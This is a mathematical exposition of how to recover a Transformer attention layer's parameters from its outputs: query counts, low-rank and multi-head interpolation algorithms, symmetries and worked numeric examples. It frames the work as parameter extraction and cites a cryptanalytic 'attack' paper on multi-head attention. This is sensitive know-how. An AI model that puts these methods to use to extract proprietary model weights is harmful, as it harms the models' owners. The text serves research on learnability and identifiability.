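Let Ω be a matrix with d rows and r columns b₁, ..., b_r, and let Ψ be a matrix with r rows ψ₁ᵀ, ..., ψ_rᵀ and d columns. If W has rank r and ΨWΩ is invertible, then

W = (WΩ)(ΨWΩ)⁻¹(ΨW).

To check this, substitute W = KᵀQ. The middle matrix becomes (ΨKᵀ)(QΩ), a product of two r × r matrices, and the right-hand side becomes

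Kᵀ(QΩ)(QΩ)⁻¹(ΨKᵀ)⁻¹(ΨKᵀ)Q = KᵀQ = W.

When W has rank r, Gaussian choices of Ψ and Ω make both r × r matrices invertible with probability one.

The learner collects the pieces as follows:

1. It finds v with d one-token queries.
2. For each of the r vectors b_k, it measures aᵀWb_k for d linearly independent vectors a and solves for Wb_k. This takes rd queries and gives WΩ.
3. It multiplies WΩ by Ψ, which gives the numbers ψᵢᵀWb_k without any new queries.
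4. It adds vectors b_{r+1}, ..., b_d to complete a basis and measures ψᵢᵀWb_j for each i and each new b_j. This takes r(d − r) queries, after which it can solve for ΨW.

Steps 2 and 4 together take rd + r(d − r) = r(2d − r) queries. Adding the d queries for v gives a total of 1,036,288 queries at width 4,096 and head dimension 128. The learner can choose all the inputs in advance and only needs to solve linear equations.

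For example, let v = (1, 1, 1) and let W be the rank-one matrix [2 0 1; 4 0 2; 6 0 3]. If b₁ and ψ₁ are both e₁, the learner measures the first column and the rest of the first row.

| a | b | Tokens a + b and b | Output y | Recovered entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | e₁ | (2, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) | 1.8808 | W₁₁ = 2 |
| e₂ | e₁ | (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) | 1.9820 | W₂₁ = 4 |
| e₃ | e₁ | (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) | 1.9975 | W₃₁ = 6 |
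| e₁ | e₂ | (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 1.5 | W₁₂ = 0 |
| e₁ | e₃ | (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1) | 1.7311 | W₁₃ = 1 |

The middle matrix is the single number W₁₁ = 2, and every other entry follows from W_ij = Wᵢ₁W₁_j/W₁₁. For instance, W₃₃ = 6 × 1/2 = 3. The five entries in the first row and first column determine all nine, so the learner needs eight queries in total instead of twelve.

The formula also gives a pair of projections, K′ = (WΩ)ᵀ and Q′ = (ΨWΩ)⁻¹ΨW. Each has r rows and d columns, and K′ᵀQ′ = W. In the example, K′ = (2, 4, 6) and Q′ = (1, 0, 0.5). The copy is therefore as compact as the original head, and its projections differ from the true ones only by the invertible change of basis that no query can reveal.

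Both methods also work on a Transformer with a bias-free ReLU layer if Aw_o ≠ 0, because two queries to this Transformer simulate one query to a plain head. Kim and Kim also extend their multi-head algorithm to low-rank score matrices.

### Why a fixed list can't be shorter

The matrices of rank r form a smooth surface, whose dimension *Signal Recovery on Algebraic Varieties Using Linear Samples* (2025) gives as 2dr − r², or r(2d − r). For any fixed list of fewer than r(2d − r) inputs, two different matrices of rank r therefore give the same answers, by the continuity argument that ruled out fewer than d² + d fixed queries for a general head. Longer inputs don't help, since their outputs are also continuous in W.

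According to *Almost everywhere injectivity conditions for the matrix recovery problem* (2017), even identifying only almost all d × d matrices of rank r takes at least r(2d − r) fixed linear measurements.

The continuity argument does not cover an adaptive learner, who chooses each input after seeing the earlier answers. A simpler argument does, if the learner uses only one-token and two-token inputs. Suppose W = 0, so every measurement returns zero. The matrices whose non-zero entries all lie in the first r columns have rank at most r and form a linear space of dimension rd. If the learner stops after fewer than rd measurements, some non-zero matrix in this space would also have returned zero every time. The learner would have chosen the same inputs and seen the same answers, so it can't tell that matrix from W = 0. Adaptivity can therefore save at most about half of the r(2d − r) queries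 in the worst case.

### One matrix or every matrix

The column-and-row scheme succeeds with probability one on any particular matrix of rank r that doesn't depend on the learner's random choices, but no single choice works for every matrix. In the example of width three, the five queries return only zeros when W₂₂ is the only non-zero entry, whatever its value.

This weakness hardly matters when the learner is trying to recover an existing head. Training fixed the weights before the learner drew any random numbers, so the learner only needs a guarantee for one unknown matrix. The weakness would matter if the model's owner could see the list of queries first and choose W to make recovery fail.

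A list of queries that works for every matrix of rank at most r must be longer. For every non-zero matrix of rank up to 2r, at least one query must have a non-zero answer, since any such matrix is the difference of two matrices of rank at most r that the list must distinguish. Eldar and colleagues report that this takes at least 2rd measurements, and they prove that 4rd − 4r² Gaussian measurements are enough when r ≤ d/2. For one fixed matrix, 2rd − r² + 1 are enough. Their measurements have an independent random coefficient for each entry of W, which a two-token query can't supply. However, Gesmundo and colleagues show that 2rd − r² + 1 generic rank-one measurements are also enough for one fixed matrix.

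The extra measurement in that count is needed because the others can fit more than one matrix. The rank-one matrix [1 2; 2 4], for example, has three independent unknowns. Suppose the learner measures W₁₂ = 2 and W₂₁ = 2, then uses a = b = (1, 1) to find that the entries add up to 9. Then W₁₁ + W₂₂ = 5, and rank one requires W₁₁W₂₂ = 4. Both [1 2; 2 4] and [4 2; 2 1] fit, so the learner needs a fourth measurement to choose between them. The column-and-row scheme can do without the extra query because it measures W₁₁, W₁₂ and W₂₁, which leaves a linear equation for W₂₂ with one solution.

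The table compares the numbers of measurements of W at width 4,096 and head dimension 128. In the rows for rank minimisation, the measurements determine W, but we know of no efficient general method for finding it.

| Method | What it recovers | Formula | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column at a time | Every W, of any rank | d² | 16,777,216 |
| Columns and rows | One fixed W of rank r | r(2d − r) | 1,032,192 |
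| Rank minimisation | One fixed W of rank r | r(2d − r) + 1 | 1,032,193 |
| Rank minimisation, independent coefficients | Every W of rank at most r | 4rd − 4r² | 2,031,616 |
| Nuclear norm, extrapolated from Cai and Zhang's simulations | Randomly generated W of rank r | 5rd | 2,621,440 |
| Nuclear norm, independent coefficients, bound cited by Eldar and colleagues | Every W of rank at most r | 16rd | 8,388,608 |

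### Unknown rank, approximate rank and unstable inverses

A learner may not know the head dimension, and the rank r of W could be lower than that dimension. The nuclear-norm program doesn't contain r, so the rank affects only how many measurements the learner should take.

In the column-and-row scheme, a rank bound that is too high makes ΨWΩ singular. The learner can then replace the inverse with the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix only on the directions that the matrix doesn't send to zero. With exact answers and Gaussian Ψ and Ω, this still returns W, but the learner makes more queries than necessary.

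Without a bound on the rank, the learner can find the rank while recovering columns. After recovering s columns Wb₁, ..., Wb_s, it measures ψᵢᵀWb_{s+1} for i from 1 to s + 1 and forms the (s + 1) × (s + 1) matrix with entries ψᵢᵀWb_k. If this matrix is invertible, the rank is greater than s, and the learner completes the new column and repeats the test. If the matrix is singular, the rank is s with probability one. All but one of the measurements in the final test are also part of step 4, so not knowing the rank adds only one query when s is below d.

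With exact answers this test is unambiguous, because a determinant is either zero or not. In practice a score matrix might have a few large singular values and many tiny ones, and recovering the large ones might be enough. For this case, Cai and Zhang show that the squared error of their estimate is at most a constant times T²/s, apart from the effect of noise, where T is the sum of all singular values after the largest s. Suppose a head of dimension 128 has 28 large singular values and 100 of size 0.01. With s = 28, T = 1 and T²/s is about 0.036, while the best possible approximation of rank 28 has a squared error of 0.01. *Faster Linear Algebra Algorithms with Structured Random Matrices* (2025) also proves an error bound for the generalised Nyström method.

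The column-and-row scheme can magnify measurement errors when its middle matrix ΨWΩ is nearly singular. Suppose the learner measures the first row and first column of the rank-one matrix [0.001 1; 1 1000]. If an error of 0.0001 turns W₁₁ into 0.0011, the formula gives 1/0.0011, or about 909, for the last entry instead of 1,000. Random combinations make an exactly singular middle matrix unlikely, but a nearly singular one is common. *Fast and stable randomized low-rank matrix approximation* warns that the matrix "will almost invariably be ill-conditioned" in numerical use.

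*Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) explains the problem geometrically. The formula projects W obliquely onto the space spanned by the columns of WΩ. Unlike a perpendicular projection, an oblique one can lengthen a vector, sometimes greatly, along with any error it contains. The stabilised version in *Fast and stable randomized low-rank matrix approximation* factors the middle matrix before inverting it and treats very small singular values as zero, which discards the directions in which the data are too weak to be reliable.

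Nuclear-norm minimisation uses more measurements, but its error under noise has a proven bound. If each measurement of W carries independent Gaussian noise of variance τ², Cai and Zhang prove that no method can have a worst-case expected squared error below τ²rd/(2m), and that their nuclear-norm method comes within a constant factor of the best possible rate when m is of order rd. With fewer than rd measurements, the worst-case expected error of any method is infinite. These bounds don't carry over directly to a noisy attention head, where the noise affects the output y rather than aᵀWb. Inverting the sigmoid multiplies the noise by a factor that grows without limit as the attention weight approaches 0 or 1.

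## Several heads whose outputs are added together

Each attention layer of the original Transformer has eight heads. The layer joins their output vectors end to end, so a read-out vector that turns the result into one number has a separate slice for each head. The output is therefore a sum,

F(X) = f₁(X) + ... + f_H(X),

where f_h is a single head with its own score matrix W_h and value vector v_h. The learner may still submit any real vectors and receives the exact value of F(X), but not the H terms separately.

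This defeats both steps of the single-head algorithm. On a one-token input, every head gives the token a weight of one, so the answers determine only the sum v₁ + ... + v_H. On the two tokens a + b and b, the layer returns

F(b) + σ(aᵀW₁b) × aᵀv₁ + ... + σ(aᵀW_Hb) × aᵀv_H,

where F(b) is the output for the single token b. The learner could invert one sigmoid, but it can't work out several scores from one sum of sigmoids.

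### Heads with the same score matrix

Some parameters cannot be determined from a layer's outputs, whichever inputs the learner chooses. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove this with a layer whose heads all have the same score matrix W. On any given input, these heads all assign the same attention weights, and each head's output is linear in its value vector. The layer therefore computes the same function as one head with score matrix W and value vector v₁ + ... + v_H. For example, with this score matrix, two heads with value vectors (1, 2) and (3, 0), two heads that both have (2, 1), and a single head with (4, 2) all give the same output on every input.

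This symmetry makes the pairs (W_h, v_h) themselves ambiguous, whereas the invertible changes of Q and K act inside one head and disappear once the learner tries to recover only W and v.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also give a condition that restores uniqueness. The token space must split into H orthogonal subspaces, one for each head, such that the value vector v_h lies in head h's subspace and W_h acts only on the part of a token inside that subspace. If every token of an input lies in head h's subspace, all the other heads output zero, because their value vectors are orthogonal to every token. The learner can therefore run the single-head algorithm separately in each subspace. With eight subspaces of dimension 64, this takes 8 × (64² + 64) = 33,280 queries, about an eighth as many as for one unrestricted head of width 512.

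The condition is very restrictive, though. It leaves each W_h with 64² = 4,096 free parameters, whereas a general 512 × 512 matrix of rank 64 has 61,440, and the architecture does not force heads to use orthogonal subspaces. The proof of uniqueness also assumes that the subspaces are fixed. If they may vary, uniqueness fails for two heads with W₁ = W₂ = 0, because (1, 1) is the sum of the orthogonal vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) but also of (1.2, 0.6) and (−0.2, 0.4).

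The algorithm must also be given a basis for each head's subspace in advance. Bhattamishra and colleagues conjecture that a learner could find these bases from second derivatives. For the tokens z + e_j and e_j, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to z, taken at z = 0, is a quarter of the sum over all heads of wv_hᵀ + v_hwᵀ, where w is column j of W_h. Each term maps head h's subspace into itself and maps every vector orthogonal to that subspace to zero. The matrices for j = 1, ..., d are therefore all block-diagonal in the right basis, and existing algorithms can search for such a basis. But the conjecture remains unproved because value queries give second derivatives only approximately and coinciding eigenvalues can make the blocks ambiguous.

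### The canonical representation

Kim and Kim do not use subspaces, and they change what the learner has to find. They merge all heads with the same score matrix into one, add their value vectors, and drop the merged head if the sum is zero. The remaining pairs (W_h, v_h) form the canonical representation of the layer.

Suppose, for example, that a layer has five heads and only three different score matrices, M₁, M₂ and M₃:

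| Score matrix | Value vectors | Sum | Canonical representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | (1, 0) and (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (M₁, (3, 1)) |
| M₂ | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | dropped |
| M₃ | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (M₃, (0, 3)) |

The five heads compute the same function as two heads. From here on, H is the number of heads in the canonical representation. In a trained network, two score matrices would hardly ever be exactly equal, so for most layers the canonical representation is the list of heads.

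Kim and Kim prove that two layers have the same canonical representation exactly when they give the same output on every three-token input. Earlier work on functional equivalence had assumed access to the full output at every position, so it didn't settle the case where only a single number at the last token is available. Bhattamishra and colleagues had left open whether any procedure can decide if two sets of multi-head parameters compute the same function. Kim and Kim's result shows that, at least for layers of this kind, one can do so by merging the heads and comparing two finite lists.

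### Why distinct heads can't cancel

The theorem would be false if heads with different score matrices could add up to zero on every input. On short inputs they can. Take three heads with score matrices W, −W and 0 and value vectors v, v and −2v. The value vectors add up to zero, so every one-token output is zero. For the tokens a + b and b, write s = aᵀWb. The output is

(σ(s) + σ(−s) − 2σ(0)) × aᵀv = 0,

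because σ(s) + σ(−s) = 1 and σ(0) = 1/2. Every two-token input has this form, so one-token and two-token inputs can't distinguish this layer from one that always outputs zero.

With a third token, the heads' outputs no longer cancel. If a + b comes before two copies of b, a head with score difference s gives the first token the weight exp(s)/(exp(s) + 2). When the three heads have score differences ln 2, −ln 2 and 0, these weights are 1/2, 1/5 and 1/3, and the summed output is (1/2 + 1/5 − 2/3) × aᵀv = aᵀv/30.

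Kim and Kim show that some three-token input always works. They replace a by ta and study how the output depends on the number t. With s_h = aᵀW_hb, the first token's weight in head h is

p_h(t) = exp(s_h t)/(exp(s_h t) + 2).

Subtracting F(b) from the output and dividing by t leaves the sum of the terms p_h(t) × aᵀv_h.

Suppose this sum is zero for every real t. Then it is also zero for every complex t at which all the terms are finite. A term with s_h ≠ 0 becomes infinite where exp(s_h t) = −2, and every such t has real part ln 2/s_h, so terms with different s_h become infinite at different points. Near one of these points, a single term grows without limit while the others stay bounded, so the sum can be zero only if that term's coefficient aᵀv_h is zero. A head with s_h = 0 contributes a constant, whose coefficient must also be zero because all the other terms are zero.

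Because the score matrices are distinct, the s_h are distinct for almost every choice of a and b. So aᵀv_h = 0 for almost every a, which means v_h = 0. Two layers with the same three-token outputs must therefore have the same total value vector for every score matrix.

Fefferman and Markel had also identified a network from the points where its complex extension diverges. The same argument fails for two tokens because the 2 in the denominator becomes a 1. Since ln 1 = 0, all the points then lie on the imaginary axis, where points from different heads can coincide.

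### Separating the heads by repeating a token

Three-token outputs determine the heads, but a learner still needs a way to compute them. Kim and Kim give an algorithm that uses longer inputs, each consisting of a + b followed by m copies of b. The earlier two-token query is the case m = 1.

In head h, the score of the first token exceeds the score of each copy by aᵀW_hb. Define

ρ_h = exp(aᵀW_hb) and c_h = aᵀv_h.

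Kim and Kim write r_h for ρ_h, but r already stands for the head dimension here. The first token attracts as much attention as ρ_h copies of b, so its weight is ρ_h/(m + ρ_h). Its contribution differs from that of b by c_h. Head h therefore returns bᵀv_h + c_hρ_h/(m + ρ_h). Subtracting F(b) from the layer's output leaves

R(m) = c₁ρ₁/(m + ρ₁) + ... + c_Hρ_H/(m + ρ_H).

Adding copies of b reduces the first token's weight at a different rate in each head. With ten copies, the weight is 0.09 in a head with ρ_h = 1 but 0.91 in a head with ρ_h = 100. The way R(m) falls as m grows therefore contains information about the individual heads.

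There are 2H unknowns, and the learner finds them from R(1), ..., R(2H). The equations aren't linear in ρ_h, but they become linear after a change of unknowns. Over a common denominator, R(m) = P(m)/D(m), where D(m) = (m + ρ₁) × ... × (m + ρ_H) and P is a polynomial of degree at most H − 1. Then

P(m) = R(m)D(m),

which is linear in the 2H unknown coefficients of P and D. The zeros of D are the numbers −ρ_h, and splitting P/D back into separate fractions gives each c_hρ_h.

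Only one fraction of this form fits the 2H answers. If P₁/D₁ and P₂/D₂ both fit, P₁D₂ − P₂D₁ would be zero at 2H points. Its degree is at most 2H − 1, so it would be zero everywhere and the two fractions would be equal. All H heads appear in the fraction only if the ρ_h are distinct and the c_h are non-zero.

For example, suppose a layer has two heads and the learner obtains

R(1) = 7/6, R(2) = 5/6, R(3) = 13/20 and R(4) = 8/15.

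Let P(z) = αz + β and D(z) = z² + γz + δ. The four equations are

- α + β = 7/6 × (1 + γ + δ)
- 2α + β = 5/6 × (4 + 2γ + δ)
- 3α + β = 13/20 × (9 + 3γ + δ)
- 4α + β = 8/15 × (16 + 4γ + δ).

Eliminating α and β leaves 13γ − 9δ = 21 and 3γ − 2δ = 5, so γ = 3 and δ = 2. Substituting these values gives α = 3 and β = 4. The fraction is therefore

R(z) = (3z + 4)/((z + 1)(z + 2)) = 1/(z + 1) + 2/(z + 2).

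The zeros of the denominator give ρ = 1 for one head and ρ = 2 for the other. The numerators 1 and 2 are the products c_hρ_h, so c = 1 for both heads. Since aᵀW_hb = ln ρ_h, it is 0 for the first head and ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for the second.

### Matching the heads across queries

Interpolation returns the heads in no particular order. If another choice of a gives ρ = 3 and ρ = 5, the learner can't tell which value belongs to the head that had ρ = 1 before. Kim and Kim solve this with a third interpolation, in which the learner uses the sum of the two choices of a. Scores add up within a head:

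(a₁ + a₂)ᵀW_hb = a₁ᵀW_hb + a₂ᵀW_hb.

The corresponding values of ρ_h therefore multiply. If the sum gives ρ = 3 and ρ = 10, then 1 belongs with 3 and 2 with 5, because the opposite pairing would give 5 and 6. The same rule applies to sums of two choices of b.

The table continues the example for a layer of width two. Its first row is the case just solved.

| a | b | Values of (ρ, c), unordered | Match |
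|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | e₁ | (1, 1), (2, 1) | Call these heads 1 and 2 |
| e₂ | e₁ | (3, 2), (5, −3) | |
| e₁ + e₂ | e₁ | (3, 3), (10, −2) | 3 = 1 × 3, so head 1 has ρ = 3 for a = e₂, b = e₁ |
| e₁ | e₂ | (3, 1), (4, 1) | |
| e₁ | e₁ + e₂ | (4, 1), (6, 1) | 4 = 1 × 4, so head 1 has ρ = 4 for a = e₁, b = e₂ |
| e₂ | e₂ | (1, −3), (2, 2) | |
| e₂ | e₁ + e₂ | (5, −3), (6, 2) | 6 = 3 × 2, so head 1 has ρ = 2 for a = b = e₂ |

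Because a and b are basis vectors, the logarithms of the matched values are the entries of the score matrices:

W₁ = [0 ln 4; ln 3 ln 2] and W₂ = [ln 2 ln 3; ln 5 0].

The values of c give v₁ = (1, 2) and v₂ = (1, −3). Each row takes four queries, and the learner also queries F(e₁). It can calculate F(e₂) and F(e₁ + e₂) from v₁ + v₂, which it has after the first three rows. In total, the learner uses 29 queries to find 12 unknown numbers.

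Basis vectors can fail. If v₂ were (1, −1), then c would be zero for head 2 when a = e₁ + e₂, and the third row would show only one head. If both score matrices had the same top-left entry, the two heads would have the same ρ in the first row, and the interpolation would merge them. Kim and Kim therefore draw two random orthogonal bases, a₁, ..., a_d and b₁, ..., b_d, and stretch each vector by a random factor between 1 and 2. For any particular layer, all the coincidences that would make the algorithm fail then have probability zero.

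For general directions aᵢ and b_j, let Ψ be the matrix with rows a₁ᵀ, ..., a_dᵀ and Ω the matrix with columns b₁, ..., b_d. After matching, the learner has the matrix S_h of scores aᵢᵀW_hb_j for each head. Since S_h = ΨW_hΩ, it computes W_h = Ψ⁻¹S_hΩ⁻¹. It recovers v_h by multiplying the vector of numbers aᵢᵀv_h by Ψ⁻¹.

### How many queries this takes

The learner needs d² pairs (aᵢ, b_j) for the scores, d − 1 pairs (a₁ + aᵢ, b₁) and d(d − 1) pairs (aᵢ, b₁ + b_j) for the matching. That makes 2d² − 1 interpolations with 2H queries each. With the single query for F(b₁), the total in Kim and Kim's theorem is

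2H(2d² − 1) + 1 = 4Hd² − 2H + 1,

and no input has more than 2H + 1 tokens. The learner can fix all the inputs in advance. For eight heads of width 512 it needs 8,388,593 queries of at most 17 tokens.

The number of queries grows only linearly with the number of heads, whereas Chen and Li's lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which can't choose their inputs, grows exponentially. The two results concern different kinds of access, but they suggest that choosing the inputs matters even more with many heads than with one.

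The count is about four times the number of unknowns, H(d² + d). One factor of two arises because half of the numbers the interpolations return are values of c_h, which are mostly repeats because they depend only on a. The other arises because the matching roughly doubles the number of interpolations. If no two heads have the same value vector, the learner can skip most of the matching, because random directions then give every head a different c_h. In the example, when a = e₂, the head with c = 2 is head 1 whatever b is. The d(d − 1) pairs (aᵢ, b₁ + b_j) become unnecessary, and the total falls to 2H(d² + d − 1) + 1, or 4,202,481 for the same eight heads. This shortcut follows from the formula for R(m) but isn't part of Kim and Kim's theorem, which also covers heads with equal value vectors.

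A learner that knows the architecture has H₀ heads, but not how many remain after merging, uses H₀ in place of H and looks for the fraction with the lowest-degree denominator that fits all 2H₀ answers. For a single head, 1/R(m) = (m + ρ)/(cρ), which is a straight line in m. The reciprocals in the worked example, 6/7, 6/5, 20/13 and 15/8, rise by unequal amounts (0.343, 0.338 and 0.337), so a single head can't have produced these answers.

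Those three steps are almost equal, so a small error in the answers could hide the second head. In Kim and Kim's experiments, the algorithm recovered every layer from outputs with 180 digits. When they rounded the outputs to 64 bits, it recovered almost none of the layers with four or eight heads. Their theorem assumes exact outputs and exact arithmetic, and it counts finding all the zeros of a polynomial of degree H as a single step.

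### Low rank with several heads

A head dimension r below d should reduce the number of queries here too. Kim and Kim adapt the matrix-sensing method from the single-head case. The learner draws L Gaussian pairs (a₀, b₀), ..., (a_{L−1}, b_{L−1}), measures a_kᵀW_hb_k for every head at once, and minimises the nuclear norm for each head separately. The same pairs work for every head because Cai and Zhang's guarantee holds simultaneously for all matrices of rank at most r.

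But matching costs more than before. Each measurement uses a new a and a new b, so the learner has to connect it to the first pair in two steps. It interpolates at (a_k, b₀) and (a₀ + a_k, b₀) to match the change in a, then at (a_k, b_k) and (a_k, b₀ + b_k) to match the change in b. Four interpolations for every pair after the first, plus one for the first, make 4L − 3. With F(b₀), the total is

2H(4L − 3) + 1 = 8HL − 6H + 1.

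L must be at least d, so that the vectors a_k determine every v_h. It must also be at least 2Crd, where C is Cai and Zhang's unspecified constant.

This is fewer than 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries only if L is less than (d² + 1)/2. With L = 2Crd, the condition is roughly C < d/(4r), half the limit for one head. C must be below 8 at width 4,096 and head dimension 128, and below 2 for the original Transformer. Cai and Zhang's proof can't give a constant below 5, and their simulations correspond to about 2.5. Even with the simulated constant, the low-rank method would use more queries than the general one at the size of the original Transformer. At width 4,096, with that constant, it would use a little under a third as many as the general one.

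The column-and-row scheme combines better with several heads because its measurements already form a grid. S_h has the same rank as W_h. If that rank is r, the first r rows and first r columns of S_h determine the rest, provided the r × r block where they cross is invertible. Random directions ensure this with probability one. The learner therefore needs only the pairs (aᵢ, b_j) with i ≤ r or j ≤ r, and there are r(2d − r) of them. For the matching it needs d − 1 pairs (a₁ + aᵢ, b₁) and r(2d − r) − d pairs (aᵢ, b₁ + b_j). The total number of queries is

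2H(2r(2d − r) − 1) + 1 = 4Hr(2d − r) − 2H + 1.

This is the general count with d² replaced by r(2d − r), so it is smaller whenever r < d. It comes from combining the two methods and is not one of Kim and Kim's theorems. The table gives the three counts for a layer of the original Transformer and for a layer of width 4,096 with 32 heads.

| | 8 heads, d = 512, r = 64 | 32 heads, d = 4,096, r = 128 |
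|---|---|---|
| Independent numbers in the layer | 495,616 | 33,161,216 |
| General algorithm | 8,388,593 | 2,147,483,585 |
| Nuclear norm, L = 5rd as in the simulations | 10,485,713 | 671,088,449 |
| Columns and rows | 1,966,065 | 132,120,513 |
| Longest input, in tokens | 17 | 65 |

### Adding a feed-forward layer

When a bias-free ReLU layer follows the attention heads, the learner can again subtract the output for −X from the output for X. The difference is the output of a plain multi-head layer with value vectors v_h = A_hw_o, where A_h contains the weights from head h to the hidden units. Kim and Kim therefore recover every W_h and A_hw_o with 2(4Hd² − 2H + 1) queries, twice as many as before, if the score matrices are distinct and no A_hw_o is zero.

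The rest of the feed-forward layer is harder to recover than with one head. On a one-token input all heads output the same vector, so the hidden units depend only on the sum A₁ + ... + A_H. A separate algorithm for feed-forward networks can't recover the individual terms of this sum. Kim and Kim use one-token inputs to find where each hidden unit switches on, then longer inputs on which different units are active and the heads produce different averages. This yields an equivalent Transformer, under the same conditions on the hidden units as their single-head result and again with no limit on the number of queries.

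The subtraction no longer works when the hidden units have biases. Suppose the single head from the earlier examples, with W = [0.5 −1; 0 2], is followed by hidden units with weight vectors (1, 1) and (0, −1), output weights 1 and −1, and biases 1 and 0.5. The outputs for the tokens e₂ and −e₂ are 2 and −1.5, so a learner that ignores the biases calculates the second entry of Aw_o as 3.5 instead of 2. For the tokens (0, 2) and (0, 1), the subtraction gives 5.2616 instead of 3.7616. The learner then calculates an attention weight of (5.2616 − 3.5)/3.5 = 0.5033 and estimates W₂₂ as about 0.013 instead of 2.

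*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports an algorithm that overcomes this problem for one-layer Transformers with a single head. For multi-head attention, Wang and colleagues independently define a canonical representative and give a polynomial-time algorithm that extracts its parameters. They describe it as the first attack on multi-head attention, though their paper and Kim and Kim's both date from August 2026. They argue that the normalisation in softmax has algebraic structure that an attacker can exploit, even though softmax has no kinks.

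Kim and Kim prove their main theorem for exact real numbers, whereas Wang and colleagues tested their algorithm from start to finish in finite precision, and recovered a layer of width 8 with six heads to an accuracy of 2⁻⁵¹. Kim and Kim allow several heads before a feed-forward layer without biases, while Wang and colleagues allow biases but report this extension only for a single head. Neither paper covers the arrangement in the original Transformer, where several heads come before a feed-forward layer with biases.

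### Recovering scores despite biases

Biases need not prevent a learner from finding the score matrices, as a simple derivation separate from Wang and colleagues' algorithm shows. The learner chooses queries so that no hidden unit crosses its switching point from one query to the next. Suppose the tokens are a + b and b, where a is short. Every attention average then lies between b and a + b. If no hidden unit is exactly at its switching point for the input b, making a short enough keeps each unit on the same side of that point. Within this small region the feed-forward layer is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant cancels when the learner subtracts one output from another.

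For one head with attention weight p on the first token, the average is b + pa. Moving from b to b + pa therefore changes the output by p times as much as moving from b to b + a. Writing T for the Transformer's output, this gives

(T(a + b, b) − T(b))/(T(a + b) − T(b)) = p = σ(aᵀWb).

In the example with biases, let b = (0, 1) and a = (0, 0.1). The one-token outputs are T(b) = 2 and T(a + b) = 2.1, and the two-token output is 2.05498. The ratio is 0.5498, so aᵀWb = ln(0.5498/0.4502) = 0.2. Since a has length 0.1, W₂₂ = 2, which is correct.

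The learner doesn't know beforehand how short a has to be. It can keep halving a until the calculated score also halves each time, which is good evidence but not proof that no unit switches. The method also requires the output to change when the token moves from b to a + b, so it fails in flat regions, such as those of the narrow-bump network that made ReLU networks hard to recover. Removing the biases wouldn't help there.

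With several heads and m copies of b, the same reasoning gives

T(a + b, b, ..., b) − T(b) = aᵀg₁ × ρ₁/(m + ρ₁) + ... + aᵀg_H × ρ_H/(m + ρ_H).

Here g_h describes how the Transformer's output responds to a small change in the output of head h near b. The right-hand side has the same form as R(m), with aᵀg_h in place of c_h. Interpolation therefore recovers the scores of every head with aᵀg_h ≠ 0. The learner can match these scores by adding scores as before, even though g_h may change with b.

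When a is short, all the ρ_h are close to 1 and the heads are hard to separate in practice. The learner can avoid this by dividing a by a large number and multiplying b by the same number, which leaves every aᵀW_hb unchanged and usually moves b further from the points where hidden units switch. The differences between outputs then become very small, so the method still depends on precise answers.

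## Rotary position encoding and full vector outputs

So far the learner has received one number per query, computed at the last token. An attention layer outputs a vector of d numbers at every token, so an observer who can read this output directly receives Nd numbers from a query of N tokens.

These outputs involve one more matrix per head, the output projection O_h, with d rows and r columns. It turns the head's result back into a vector of width d. If p_h(i, n) is the weight that token n gives to token i in head h, the output at token n is the sum of

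p_h(i, n) × U_hxᵢ, where U_h = O_hV_h,

over all heads h and tokens i. The value-output product U_h plays the part that the value vector v_h played before, but it is a d × d matrix of rank at most r. It has a symmetry like that of the query-key pair: replacing V_h by BV_h and O_h by O_hB⁻¹ leaves U_h unchanged for any invertible B.

### When two layers compute the same function

*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) characterises the symmetries of such a layer. As *Functional Equivalence in Attention* states the theorem, it compares two layers of the same width and head dimension, possibly with different numbers of heads, under two conditions:

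- All the matrices Q_h, K_h, V_h and O_h have rank r.
- No two heads in the same layer have the same score matrix.

If the layers give the same output on every input of every length, they have the same number of heads. Reordering the heads and applying an invertible change to each query-key pair and each value-output pair then turns one layer into the other.

The rank condition rules out parameters that have no effect on the output. If K_h were zero, every score in that head would be zero, so Q_h could be anything. If V_h were zero, the head would contribute nothing, and we couldn't tell whether it existed. Rank r also ensures that two pairs of projections have the same product only if an invertible change turns one pair into the other.

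When heads have the same score matrix, the layer's output depends only on the sum of their value-output products U_h. For example, suppose two heads of dimension one share a score matrix and have the products [1 0; 0 0] and [0 0; 0 1]. Replacing these with [0.5 0.5; 0.5 0.5] and [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5] keeps the sum the same, so the layer's output doesn't change. Reordering and invertible changes can't turn one layer into the other, because reordering only permutes the products and invertible changes don't alter them. With scalar outputs, one head could replace both. Here it can't, because the sum has rank two and the product of a head of dimension one has rank at most one.

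Both conditions hold for almost all choices of weights. Each score matrix and each value-output product then contributes r(2d − r) to the layer's identifiable dimension, for a total of 2Hr(2d − r). For the original Transformer's eight heads, the total is 983,040, compared with 1,048,576 weights. The scalar output determined only 495,616 numbers, because it determined only a single vector v_h from each value-output product.

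### How many inputs are enough?

Full outputs also reduce the number of queries. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm that recovers one head of width d from d + 1 inputs, provided U has rank d. The one-token inputs e₁, ..., e_d return the columns of U. The last input contains the zero vector and e₁, ..., e_d together. The output at each token is then a weighted average of the zero vector and the columns of U. Those columns are linearly independent, so the output determines all the weights. The zero token always has score zero, so W_ij is the logarithm of the ratio of eᵢ's weight to the zero token's weight in the output at e_j.

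For example, let W = [0.5 −1; 0 2] and U = [2 0; 0 1]. On the input (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), the layer returns about (0.904, 0.274) at the second token. Dividing the first coordinate by 2 gives the weights 0.452 and 0.274 for e₁ and e₂, which leaves 0.274 for the zero token. The first column of W is therefore ln(0.452/0.274) = 0.5 and ln(0.274/0.274) = 0. At the third token the output is (0.084, 0.844), so the weights for the zero token, e₁ and e₂ are 0.114, 0.042 and 0.844, and their log-ratios give the second column, −1 and 2. Three inputs determine all eight entries of W and U.

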